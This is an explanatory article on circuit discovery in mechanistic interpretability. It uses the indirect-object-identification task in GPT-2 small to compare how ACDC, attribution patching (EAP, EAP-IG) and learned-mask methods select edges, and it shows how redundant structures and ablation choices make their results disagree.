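# When circuit discovery methods disagree about which components explain a model's behavior

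## What a circuit is and how one is judged

Circuit discovery explains a behavior of a neural network by finding the small part of the network that produces it. A researcher picks a narrow task, such as completing one kind of sentence, and looks for the circuit, which is the set of internal connections that accounts for the network's performance on that task. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a trained network as well as its outputs. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the hope that knowledge of a model's inner workings will make its critical behaviors easier to detect and control.

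Researchers developed many of the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, so testing its connections thoroughly is practical.

### The model as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), read from the stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, while MLPs transform the information at a single position.

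Because components only add to the stream, its value at any layer equals the input's original representation plus the sum of all earlier components' outputs (setting aside a rescaling step that most analyses treat as harmless). This view comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). On this view, a head in layer 9 receives a separate contribution from every component in layers 0 to 8, not just layer 8, so we can draw the model as a graph. Its nodes are heads and MLPs, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component's input.

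GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. A head takes three inputs: a query and a key, which together determine where it attends, and a value, which determines what it copies. Each earlier component therefore has three edges into each later head, but only one into each later MLP. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) counts these edges. A head in layer b has 1 + 13b sources, namely the input and 13 components for every earlier layer, so a layer-9 head has 118 sources and 354 incoming edges. The total for all heads, all MLPs and the final output is 32,491 edges. Most of these, 28,512, connect one head to another (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026).

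The total depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) treat this as a choice to make before the search starts, since nodes could also be single neurons or be separate for each token position. The graph with 32,491 edges merges positions. This choice affects the result because an edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can score close to zero when a method adds its scores across positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) showed this on GPT-2 small in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*.

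### One task, two prompts

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyzed it in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token, so the natural measure of performance is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

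Most of what the model computes on this sentence is unrelated to choosing between the two names. Some of it handles grammar, and some works out that a name should come next. To isolate the choice, researchers use a second prompt that differs only in the detail that determines the answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name, so that the sentence ends "Sally gave a drink to". Now neither Mary nor John appears twice, and the model gives them about equal probability. The original is called the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. A closer pair makes a better control because, as *How to think about activation patching* points out, circuits common to both prompts behave the same way in each, so swapping signals between the two runs leaves them undisturbed.

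Swapping signals between runs is activation patching. Take head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of three that Wang and colleagues named "name mover heads" because they attend to an earlier name and copy it to the output. Patching in the direction known as noising goes like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of head 9.9.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but put the saved output in place of the one head 9.9 computes. Let every later layer calculate as usual.
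3. Compare the logit difference with that of an undisturbed clean run.

If the difference falls from, say, 3.6 to 2.6, the head was carrying information that the model needed. In denoising, the researcher instead saves the head's output on the clean prompt, inserts it into the corrupted run, and checks whether the logit difference rises from around zero towards 3.6. To test a single edge, the researcher substitutes the saved signal only in the input to one later component.

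Noising and denoising can identify different components in the same model, even when both are done correctly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why with a toy example in which components A and B both feed a third, C. Suppose C works only if A and B both send the right signal. Noising either one breaks the behavior, so noising finds both, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. Now suppose C needs the right signal from only one of them. Noising A alone does nothing because B still sends the right signal, while denoising either one restores the behavior.

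GPT-2 small has spare parts of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this job had taken it over.

### Faithfulness

Patching one component at a time produces candidates. To judge a whole circuit, a researcher runs the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, meaning that some uninformative value replaces each outside signal. Hanna and colleagues use the value from the corrupted run. Write z_u for the output of an earlier component u in the current run, z′_u for its output on the corrupted prompt, and i for a switch that equals 1 if the edge from u is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Each component then receives the sum, over all its incoming edges, of

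i · z_u + (1 − i) · z′_u

With every switch on, this is an ordinary clean run, and with every switch off it is an ordinary corrupted run. (Other researchers put in an average signal or zero, which can change the verdict considerably.)

Faithfulness measures how close the circuit comes to the full model. Let b be the full model's score on the clean prompts, b′ its score on the corrupted prompts, and m the score with only the circuit intact. Then

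faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.6 on clean prompts and 0.1 on corrupted ones, and the circuit alone reaches 2.9. Its faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.1) / (3.6 − 0.1) = 0.80, meaning the circuit recovers 80% of the drop in logit difference caused by changing the name.

The score can go above 1 or below 0, and Barez and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to interpret. Values above 1 can easily occur in IOI because GPT-2 small has heads that reduce its preference for the correct name, and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. In the example, m = 4.3 would give a faithfulness of 1.2, and exceeding the model's performance would make the circuit a worse description of the model.

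Researchers also want circuits to be small. Hanna and colleagues aimed for a faithfulness of at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the model's edges (roughly 325 to 650). Conmy and colleagues reduced the circuit to 68 edges on a task about comparing years.

### Sufficiency, necessity, completeness, minimality

A high faithfulness score is evidence that a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it still produces the behavior when researchers ablate the rest of the model. A circuit is necessary if ablating only the circuit impairs the behavior. Barez and colleagues note that many authors call a circuit faithful only when it is both sufficient and necessary, although the formula above tests only sufficiency. They add that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

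Wang and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only circuit C is intact, and let M be the whole model.

- **Completeness:** for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small. If one damages the circuit and the model in the same way, they should still perform alike.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit there is some set K of other circuit components such that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each component must matter at least once certain others are gone.

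Their toy case illustrates the differences with a model that has two identical, separate sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to produce the right answer.

| Proposed circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ alone | yes | no | no | yes |
| C₂ alone | yes | no | no | yes |
| C₁ and C₂ together | yes | yes | yes | yes |

C₁ fails the completeness test because removing all of it leaves the proposed circuit empty, while the full model can still perform the task using C₂. C₁ and C₂ together still count as minimal, because every part of C₁ matters once C₂ is deleted, and vice versa.

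Completeness is the test that would single out one answer here, but it is the hardest to carry out. The circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand for IOI has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million subsets, so they could only test a sample. Their circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference, and it looked complete when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the subsets that most violated completeness, they found gaps of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly as large as the full effect. They also found that a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer, was comparably faithful. Hanna and colleagues expect that a circuit both faithful and complete would be close to unique, while many circuits can reach any given level of faithfulness. They did not test completeness, citing the computation required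 and the lack of a sensible rule for choosing the ablations. An automated search that looks only for faithfulness and small size can return either C₁ or C₂, because those criteria don't favor one over the other.

### Comparing two circuits

The usual measure of similarity between two circuits is Jaccard overlap, the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either. If two circuits have 200 edges each and share 100, they contain 300 different edges in total, so their overlap is 100/300, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit's edges are also in the other. Differences in size also lower the score. A 100-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 500-edge one has an overlap of only 0.20 with it.

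Some overlap will occur by chance. Two circuits of k edges drawn at random from a graph with E edges share k²/E edges on average, which gives an overlap of about k/(2E − k). For 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, this means 1.2 shared edges and an overlap of 0.3%. The expected overlap rises with circuit size, to 0.8% at 500 edges, 1.6% at 1,000 and 8.3% at 5,000.

The overlap expected by chance also depends heavily on the pool of candidates. Two random sets of 26 heads out of GPT-2 small's 144 overlap by about 10%, so chance agreement is much more likely on heads than on edges. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports an extreme case. Repeated extractions from the same model checkpoint gave top-ten lists of edge groups that overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random draws from the available candidates overlapped by as much as 0.75 to 0.77.

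For edges in GPT-2 small, by contrast, the chance level is so low that almost any method exceeds it, so Mahale treats beating it as weak evidence. Comparing circuits for different tasks sets a more demanding standard. Hanna and colleagues found that their circuits for unrelated tasks in GPT-2 small often had edge overlaps between 0.05 and 0.15. An overlap of 0.10 between two circuits for the same task would therefore be far above chance, but no higher than is common for unrelated tasks.

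Researchers commonly speak of "the IOI circuit", as if each model and task had exactly one circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe this assumption as increasingly in doubt. The evidence for a circuit is usually that intervening on one set of components changed the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that this leaves open whether some other set would have done just as well. Discovery methods also differ. Some ablate edges one after another, some estimate every edge's effect from gradients, and some train a set of on/off switches. If two methods return different edges for the same model and task, one of them may be wrong, both may be right, as C₁ and C₂ would be, or they may have measured different things, as noising and denoising do.

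## How the three families of methods choose edges

GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges allow 2^32,491 possible circuits, a number almost 9,800 digits long. No one can test them all, so every discovery method uses a shortcut. The shortcuts differ in how they treat edges that depend on one another, and two such edges are enough to make the methods disagree.

### ACDC

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, automates a search that researchers used to do by hand. It starts at the model's output and works back towards the input, discarding connections that seem not to matter. To measure the damage from each removal, Conmy and colleagues use KL divergence, a comparison of two sets of next-token probabilities. It is 0 when the two are identical, and it grows as they move apart. The algorithm goes like this:

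1. Treat the whole model as the current circuit and choose a threshold τ. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every component's output.
2. Start with the component closest to the output.
3. Replace the signal on one of its incoming edges with the saved corrupted signal. Leave all earlier removals in place and run the clean prompts.
4. Check how much this removal raised the KL divergence from the full model. If the rise is less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
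5. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move one component further back, until every edge has had its test.

ACDC tests each edge in a model that earlier removals have already changed, and it never retests an edge it has removed, even if a later removal would have made that edge essential. The visiting order therefore matters. Conmy and colleagues normally went from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones within a layer. On one task, continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the text, they got better results by taking the heads in increasing order. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports that switching between reverse, random and index order significantly affects ACDC's performance.

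Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that a higher threshold, τ, gives a smaller circuit but lets it differ more from the full model. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model that completes Python documentation (the "docstring" task). At τ = 0.095, the circuit left out head 1.2, which earlier researchers had judged helpful but not essential. At τ = 0.005, the circuit grew to 258 edges and included the head.

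τ limits how much each removal can raise the KL divergence, not the total increase, so small increases can add up. With τ = 0.01, a run could accept 100 removals that each add 0.009 and end with a KL divergence of 0.9 from the full model. For comparison, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.69 as the KL divergence of guessing at random between the two names in IOI.

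ACDC is also slow because it needs a new run of the model for every edge. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on 200 IOI examples with one H100, a data-center chip, and it took 18,783 seconds, or a little over five hours.

### Attribution patching: EAP and EAP-IG

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the effect of ablating every edge at once. It relies on gradients, which give the rate at which a score would change if an internal signal moved slightly. Let L be a loss that rises as the model does worse, such as the logit difference multiplied by −1. For an edge that carries the signal z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one, the score is

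(z′ − z) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of L at the receiving component's input on the clean prompt. This is the first-order term of a Taylor series. In other words, EAP takes the slope of L at the clean signal and assumes that L keeps changing at that rate all the way to the corrupted signal. If a signal falls from 1 to 0 and L has a slope of −2, the estimated rise in loss is (0 − 1) × (−2) = 2.

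The method needs only two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients). The run on the corrupted prompt gives every z′, the run on the clean prompt gives every z, and the backward pass gives every gradient. Because a component's input is a sum, all the edges into it share one gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, average the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top k. Bhaskar and colleagues found that EAP took 21 seconds on 200 examples, while ACDC took five hours on the same examples.

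EAP's estimates can be poor. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared its scores with the effects they measured by patching each edge and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). EAP also tended to overestimate effects by a factor of about two. Even so, it was better than ACDC overall at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand, doing better on two of three tasks. Accurate approximation cannot explain that success, and Syed and colleagues warn that the hand-found circuits are imperfect standards.

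EAP does not work with KL divergence. It takes its gradient at the clean run, where KL divergence compares the model's output with itself. The divergence there is 0, its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific measures, such as logit difference.

A similar failure can affect single edges under any measure. For example, a component might output min(1, 2a), where the signal a is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Ablating a reduces the output from 1 to 0. But the output stops rising once a reaches 0.5, so the gradient at a = 1 is zero and EAP gives this essential edge a score of 0.

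EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, repairs this by averaging gradients along the path between the two prompts. The "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to an output. The score becomes

(z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(k/m), summed over k = 1 to m

where ∇L(k/m) is the gradient when the model runs on a blend of the two prompts. The blend is made of token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words, and a fraction k/m of it comes from the clean prompt. In the example, the slope of min(1, 2a) is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The exact average is 1, which matches the true effect of the ablation. Blending also makes KL divergence usable, because the gradient is no longer zero once the input differs from the clean prompt.

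In principle EAP-IG takes m times as long as EAP, but Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. They built the circuits with a greedy search over the scored edges, which gave more faithful results than taking the highest-scoring edges. Two analysts with identical EAP-IG scores can therefore report different circuits if they select edges differently.

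Results from GPT-2 small may not carry over to larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits of matched size in models with more than 160 million parameters. EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%.

### Learned masks

The third family of methods treats the choice of edges as a training problem. Gradient descent cannot adjust the on/off switches i in the faithfulness formula, so these methods let each switch take any value between 0 and 1. An edge with i = 0.7 carries 70% of the clean signal and 30% of the corrupted one. Training adjusts all the switches together while the model's weights stay fixed.

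Cao, Sanh and Rush designed Subnetwork Probing, the oldest of these methods, in 2021 to find the part of a model that holds linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits. Their version trains a mask over components to minimize KL divergence plus a penalty, weighted by λ, for keeping components switched on. It then rounds every mask value to 0 or 1. Because the mask applies to components instead of edges, the resulting circuit contains every edge between the surviving components, whereas ACDC can remove some of those edges individually.

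Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, gives each edge its own switch. Training works as follows:

1. Assign every edge a trainable number.
2. At each training step, add random noise to these numbers and squeeze the results into the range from 0 to 1. Stretch that range slightly, to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and cut off whatever lies outside 0 to 1. Many switches then land exactly on 0 or 1. (The technical name for this is the hard concrete distribution.)
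3. Run the model with the mixed signals and compute the loss, which is the KL divergence from the full model plus λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)². Here s is the sparsity, meaning the share of edges that are off, and t is the target.
4. Adjust the trainable numbers to lower the loss. Adjust λ₁ and λ₂ in the opposite direction, so that pressure builds when sparsity falls short.
5. After the last step, round each switch to 0 or 1.

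The target rises gradually, over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps in the GPT-2 runs. Edge Pruning also has a switch for each component, and an edge stays on only if its sending component does. Without these switches, training had trouble reaching high sparsity. Edge Pruning took about 46 minutes on the 200 IOI examples and hardly longer on 100,000, because the number of training steps stayed the same.

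DiscoGP, from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, masks the model's individual weights as well as its edges. It also adds noise to trainable numbers, but it rounds each switch before running the model. Rounding would normally block the gradient, so during the backward pass DiscoGP uses the gradient of the unrounded value, a trick known as the straight-through estimator. The circuit therefore never runs with half-open edges during training. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) writes the whole objective as

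L = L_fidelity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse

- L_fidelity is −log p(ŷ), where ŷ is the full model's own prediction and p(ŷ) is the probability that the circuit gives it.
- L_complete concerns the rest of the model, with the circuit taken out. It is lowest when this remainder spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, as if guessing.
- L_sparse is the share of weights and edges still switched on.

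Subnetwork Probing and Edge Pruning have no counterpart to L_complete. This matters for redundant edges, as the worked example will show. DiscoGP also replaces missing signals with zero, while Edge Pruning uses corrupted signals. Researchers can apply DiscoGP to edges alone, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) does.

Because mask-based methods train masks to reproduce a target output, they may find a circuit for a behavior the model never had. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by shuffling weights within the layers of a trained model, which destroyed its ability to continue repeated sequences. They then searched the damaged model for circuits that matched the original's outputs. Subnetwork Probing got closer to those outputs when removed signals were set to zero, and to some extent when they were replaced with signals from corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues took this as evidence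 that Subnetwork Probing is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

### A worked example with two inputs

We can run every method by hand on Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example if we add numbers to it. A component receives two signals, a and b, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the component's output is also the model's score. L is therefore minus the output, and a positive edge score means that ablating the edge hurts the model's performance.

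First let the output be min(1, a + b). Either signal is enough to produce the full output of 1, as in a logical OR.

Ablating a alone leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and so does ablating b alone. Noising therefore gives both edges an effect of 0. Denoising either edge alone raises the output from 0 to 1, which is an effect of 1.

If ACDC tries removing a first, the output stays at 1, so it removes a permanently. When it then tries removing b, the output falls to min(1, 0 + 0) = 0, so it keeps b. If it had started with b, it would have kept a instead.

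At the clean point, a + b is 2, well past the level where the output stops rising. The gradient is therefore zero for both inputs, so EAP gives each a score of 0.

EAP-IG averages the slope of the output along the path from the corrupted to the clean prompt. If both signals rise steadily from 0 to 1, then at a fraction t of the way the output is min(1, 2t). Its slope with respect to each input is 1 until t = 0.5 and 0 after that, so the exact average gives each edge 0.5. With five steps, at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slope is 1 only at the first two, so each edge gets 0.4.

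For a learned mask, let p and q be the probabilities that the edges from a and b are on. The output is missing only if both are off, so the expected loss is

(1 − p)(1 − q) + λ(p + q)

With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 if the mask keeps one edge, 0.2 if it keeps both and 1 if it keeps neither. The starting values of p and q determine which edge it keeps. If training starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, both probabilities rise at first, but p rises faster. When p reaches 1, the edge from b adds nothing further but still incurs the penalty, so q falls to 0. If the two starting values are swapped, the mask keeps the edge from b instead.

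DiscoGP's completeness loss changes this outcome. If the circuit contains only a, the rest of the model still has b and still gets the right answer, which L_complete penalizes. If this penalty is larger than the penalty for one more edge, the best mask keeps both.

Now let the output be max(0, a + b − 1), a logical AND, which is 1 when both signals are present and 0 when either is missing. The patching results are reversed: each input has an effect of 1 under noising and 0 under denoising. ACDC keeps both edges. The slope at the clean point is 1, so EAP gives each edge a score of 1. Along the path the output is max(0, 2t − 1), which is flat for the first half and rises for the second, so the exact EAP-IG average is again 0.5. The mask's expected loss becomes 1 − pq + λ(p + q). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2 with both edges, 1 with neither and 1.1 with one. Training from the same starting point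 ends with both edges on.

| Procedure | Either input suffices: min(1, a + b) | Both inputs needed: max(0, a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Noising one input | 0 for each | 1 for each |
| Denoising one input | 1 for each | 0 for each |
| ACDC | keeps the last one visited | keeps both |
| EAP | 0 for each | 1 for each |
| EAP-IG, exact average | 0.5 for each | 0.5 for each |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 0.4 for each | 0.6 for each |
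| Mask with fidelity and sparsity losses | keeps one, depending on the start | keeps both |
| Mask with completeness loss added | keeps both | keeps both |

EAP's zeros for the redundant inputs are exactly what patching each edge by hand would give, because ablating either input alone has no effect on the output. EAP-IG's 0.5 is wrong as an estimate of that effect. EAP-IG instead divides the joint effect of the two edges between them, so that their scores add up to 1, the total change in output. EAP's scores add up to 0 for the redundant pair and to 2 for the pair where both inputs are needed.

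The score of 0.5 depends on both signals rising at a steady rate. In a real model, EAP-IG blends the token embeddings, and a signal several layers later may not rise steadily. If a + b passed 1 after only a tenth of the path, each redundant edge would score 0.1 and could easily be left out of the circuit.

Researchers have checked much of this on tiny transformers. Conmy and colleagues built an OR gate from two attention heads and an MLP. ACDC found one of the two inputs. Subnetwork Probing also found one, along with several parts that did nothing, and an older gradient method closely related to attribution patching found neither. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ran similar tests with an AND gate, an OR gate and an "adder", whose output is a + b. Its results for ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning match the table. All three methods found both inputs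 to the adder, because each input contributes independently of the other.

Chen and colleagues also list DiscoGP among the methods that find only part of an OR gate. But the mask method they ran was Edge Pruning, which lacks DiscoGP's completeness loss, so their experiment does not show whether DiscoGP has the same limitation.

### How common these structures are in real models

Chen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in GPT-2 small on three tasks: IOI, comparing years, and choosing between words such as "themselves" and "herself". They ran ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning once each with noising and once each with denoising, keeping the same number of edges both times. They classified an edge as AND if it appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if it appeared only in the denoising circuit, and adder if it appeared in both.

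All three types of edge appeared in large numbers, but their proportions depended on the method. With ACDC, the split was roughly even. In a combined IOI circuit of 5,000 edges, the smallest group had 1,477 edges and the largest had 2,043. With Edge Pruning, the groups ranged from 920 to 2,833 edges, and adder edges were by far the most common. OR edges made up at least 18% of the circuit with either method.

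These counts could be too low or too high. On an OR gate, the noising run of ACDC keeps one input and the denoising run keeps both. The input that appears in both circuits is then labeled adder, so the rule misses one OR edge from every such gate. An adder edge with a middling effect, however, may be kept in one run and narrowly dropped in the other, and would then be mislabeled AND or OR. Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits equal in size to limit this second problem, after finding that unequal sizes made the labels less reliable.

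A more direct test is to remove edges and observe the effect. For pairs of edges leading into the same component, Chen and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much that component affected the model's output.

| Label | Both edges intact | One edge removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Adder | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0.00 |

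The match with the ideal gates is close, but part of it is guaranteed because the labels already reflect how the edges respond to single interventions. The roles of the heads provide separate evidence. In the IOI circuit, OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads that have the same function, which fits the known backup behavior in GPT-2 small. AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. For example, heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word need signals from both heads that detect repeats and heads that attend to the previous word.

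If redundancy is common, removing a circuit found by noising should leave working alternatives behind. Chen and colleagues removed 500-edge IOI circuits and measured the remaining model's accuracy. It was 61% after they removed EAP's noising circuit, but 38% after they removed a circuit of the same size whose edges were scored by noising and denoising together. The drop was smaller for Edge Pruning (55% to 43%) and ACDC (53% to 51%). It makes sense that EAP showed the largest drop, because it is the method that should miss redundant inputs entirely.

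This is good evidence that OR-like structures are common enough to affect the circuits people report for GPT-2 small. It covers only one small model and three simple tasks, so these structures may be more or less common elsewhere. The scheme has no label for some interactions, such as XOR, where the output is active only when exactly one of two inputs is present.

### Disagreements that better data would not remove

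Even with unlimited prompts and exact calculations, the methods would return different edges wherever inputs are redundant, because they define importance differently. Each result would be correct by its method's own definition. With noising, ACDC and a sparse mask would keep one of two redundant edges, EAP would keep neither, and EAP-IG would often keep both. With denoising, the methods would disagree about jointly necessary edges instead.

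The methods also disagree about edges that work against the right answer. Removing such an edge raises the logit difference, so ACDC discards it when set to keep the logit difference high. EAP ranks edges by the absolute value of their effects, so an edge with an effect of −0.3 ranks above one with +0.2. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed the heads that oppose the correct name when it used logit difference, and recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

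The choice of measure can also change which edges seem important. KL divergence depends on the probabilities of all possible next words, whereas the logit difference in IOI depends only on the scores of two names. An edge that makes the model expect a name, without favoring either one, can therefore have a large effect on KL divergence and none on the logit difference. ACDC normally uses KL divergence and EAP cannot, so comparing the two methods in their usual forms also compares two measures. Yu and colleagues argue that KL divergence unfairly penalizes a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task.

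Other disagreements come from mistakes. EAP is meant to estimate the effect of ablating an edge, so its score of 0 for the essential input of min(1, 2a) is wrong. More prompts would not correct this, because the flat slope is a property of the model, but patching that edge would reveal the error. There is also no deep conflict when two methods rank edges identically but stop at different circuit sizes.

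A rough calculation can estimate how much disagreement redundancy alone could cause. Suppose two equally faithful circuits have 200 edges each. They share 140 edges that have no substitute, and each of the other 60 is one of two interchangeable inputs. If the choices between those inputs are random and independent, the circuits will agree on about 30 of them, giving 170 shared edges out of 230 and a Jaccard overlap of 0.74. Even if all 200 edges were chosen this way, the circuits would share about 100, for an overlap of 0.33. An overlap well below 0.33 would need further explanation if each circuit keeps one edge from every redundant pair.

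## Why a circuit depends on how the rest of the model is switched off

Methods can also return different edges because researchers switch off, or ablate, the rest of the model in different ways. A circuit has to supply whatever the ablated part no longer supplies, which depends on the values that replace the ablated signals. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) argues that the best circuit for a set of prompts is therefore defined only once the researcher has also chosen the ablation and the performance metric.

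### What each kind of ablation removes

A signal has two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) sets out for attention heads. One is its average over some reference set of prompts, and the other is its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Suppose a signal is 6 when the right answer is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John". Its average is 5, and the remaining +1 or −1 identifies the name. On a prompt whose answer is "Mary", the main kinds of ablation work like this:

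| Ablation | Replacement | The 6 becomes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | The average over a reference set of prompts | 5 | Whatever those prompts have in common |
| Resample | The signal's value on another prompt | 4, if the answer there is "John" | Whatever the two prompts have in common, plus information about the wrong one |
| Noise | The value after adding random numbers to the embeddings of key words | Unpredictable | Whatever survives the noise |
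| Optimal | A constant trained to do the least damage | Depends on training | Nothing specific to the current prompt |

Resampling also goes by the name of interchange ablation, or counterfactual ablation when the other prompt is a close match.

Zero ablation removes the constant 5 along with the name, and later components may rely on that constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model.

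Mean ablation and resampling both keep the constant, but only resampling pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues saw this in Pythia 2.8B, a language model, when it had to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model left its accuracy at roughly 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling the whole model reduced accuracy to 0%, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tried three kinds of ablation on a model with 32 billion parameters and also found counterfactual ablation the most damaging.

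### Rescoring the published IOI circuit

Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define an ablation method:

1. **Granularity:** whether the graph consists of heads and MLPs, whole layers, single neurons or something else.
2. **Component type:** whether to ablate nodes, edges or complete paths from input to output.
3. **Value:** what replaces the signal.
4. **Token positions:** whether to ablate at every position or only at some.
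5. **Direction:** whether to remove clean signals or restore them.
6. **Set:** whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the hand-built IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87% by mean-ablating nodes at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially, and the median at those same positions was well over 100%. Edge ablation tests the proposed circuit more closely, because node ablation leaves every edge between two circuit heads intact, even edges that are not part of the circuit. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

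Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues argue that these results would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to choose different edges.

A circuit's score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

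Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. These outliers are weak evidence against the circuit, because they can arise whenever the full model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. But the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few extreme values cannot explain. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

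The docstring circuit was similarly sensitive. With edge ablation, it scored much better under mean ablation than under resampling.

### How the ablation helps define the task

These results show that scores change with the ablation. To show that the correct circuit can change too, Miller and colleagues needed a model whose algorithm they knew, so they used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One Tracr model, X-Proportion, outputs the share of characters so far that are x. Given y, x, z, x, w, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

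An edge in this model runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The model uses this edge only for the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling replaces them with identical values and the model still works. The edge is therefore not part of the circuit under resampling. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the edge counts as essential.

Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods on this model: ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP, which scores heads by their gradients. They treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct but ran the searches with resampling, and none of the methods fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues treated the resampling circuit as correct, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

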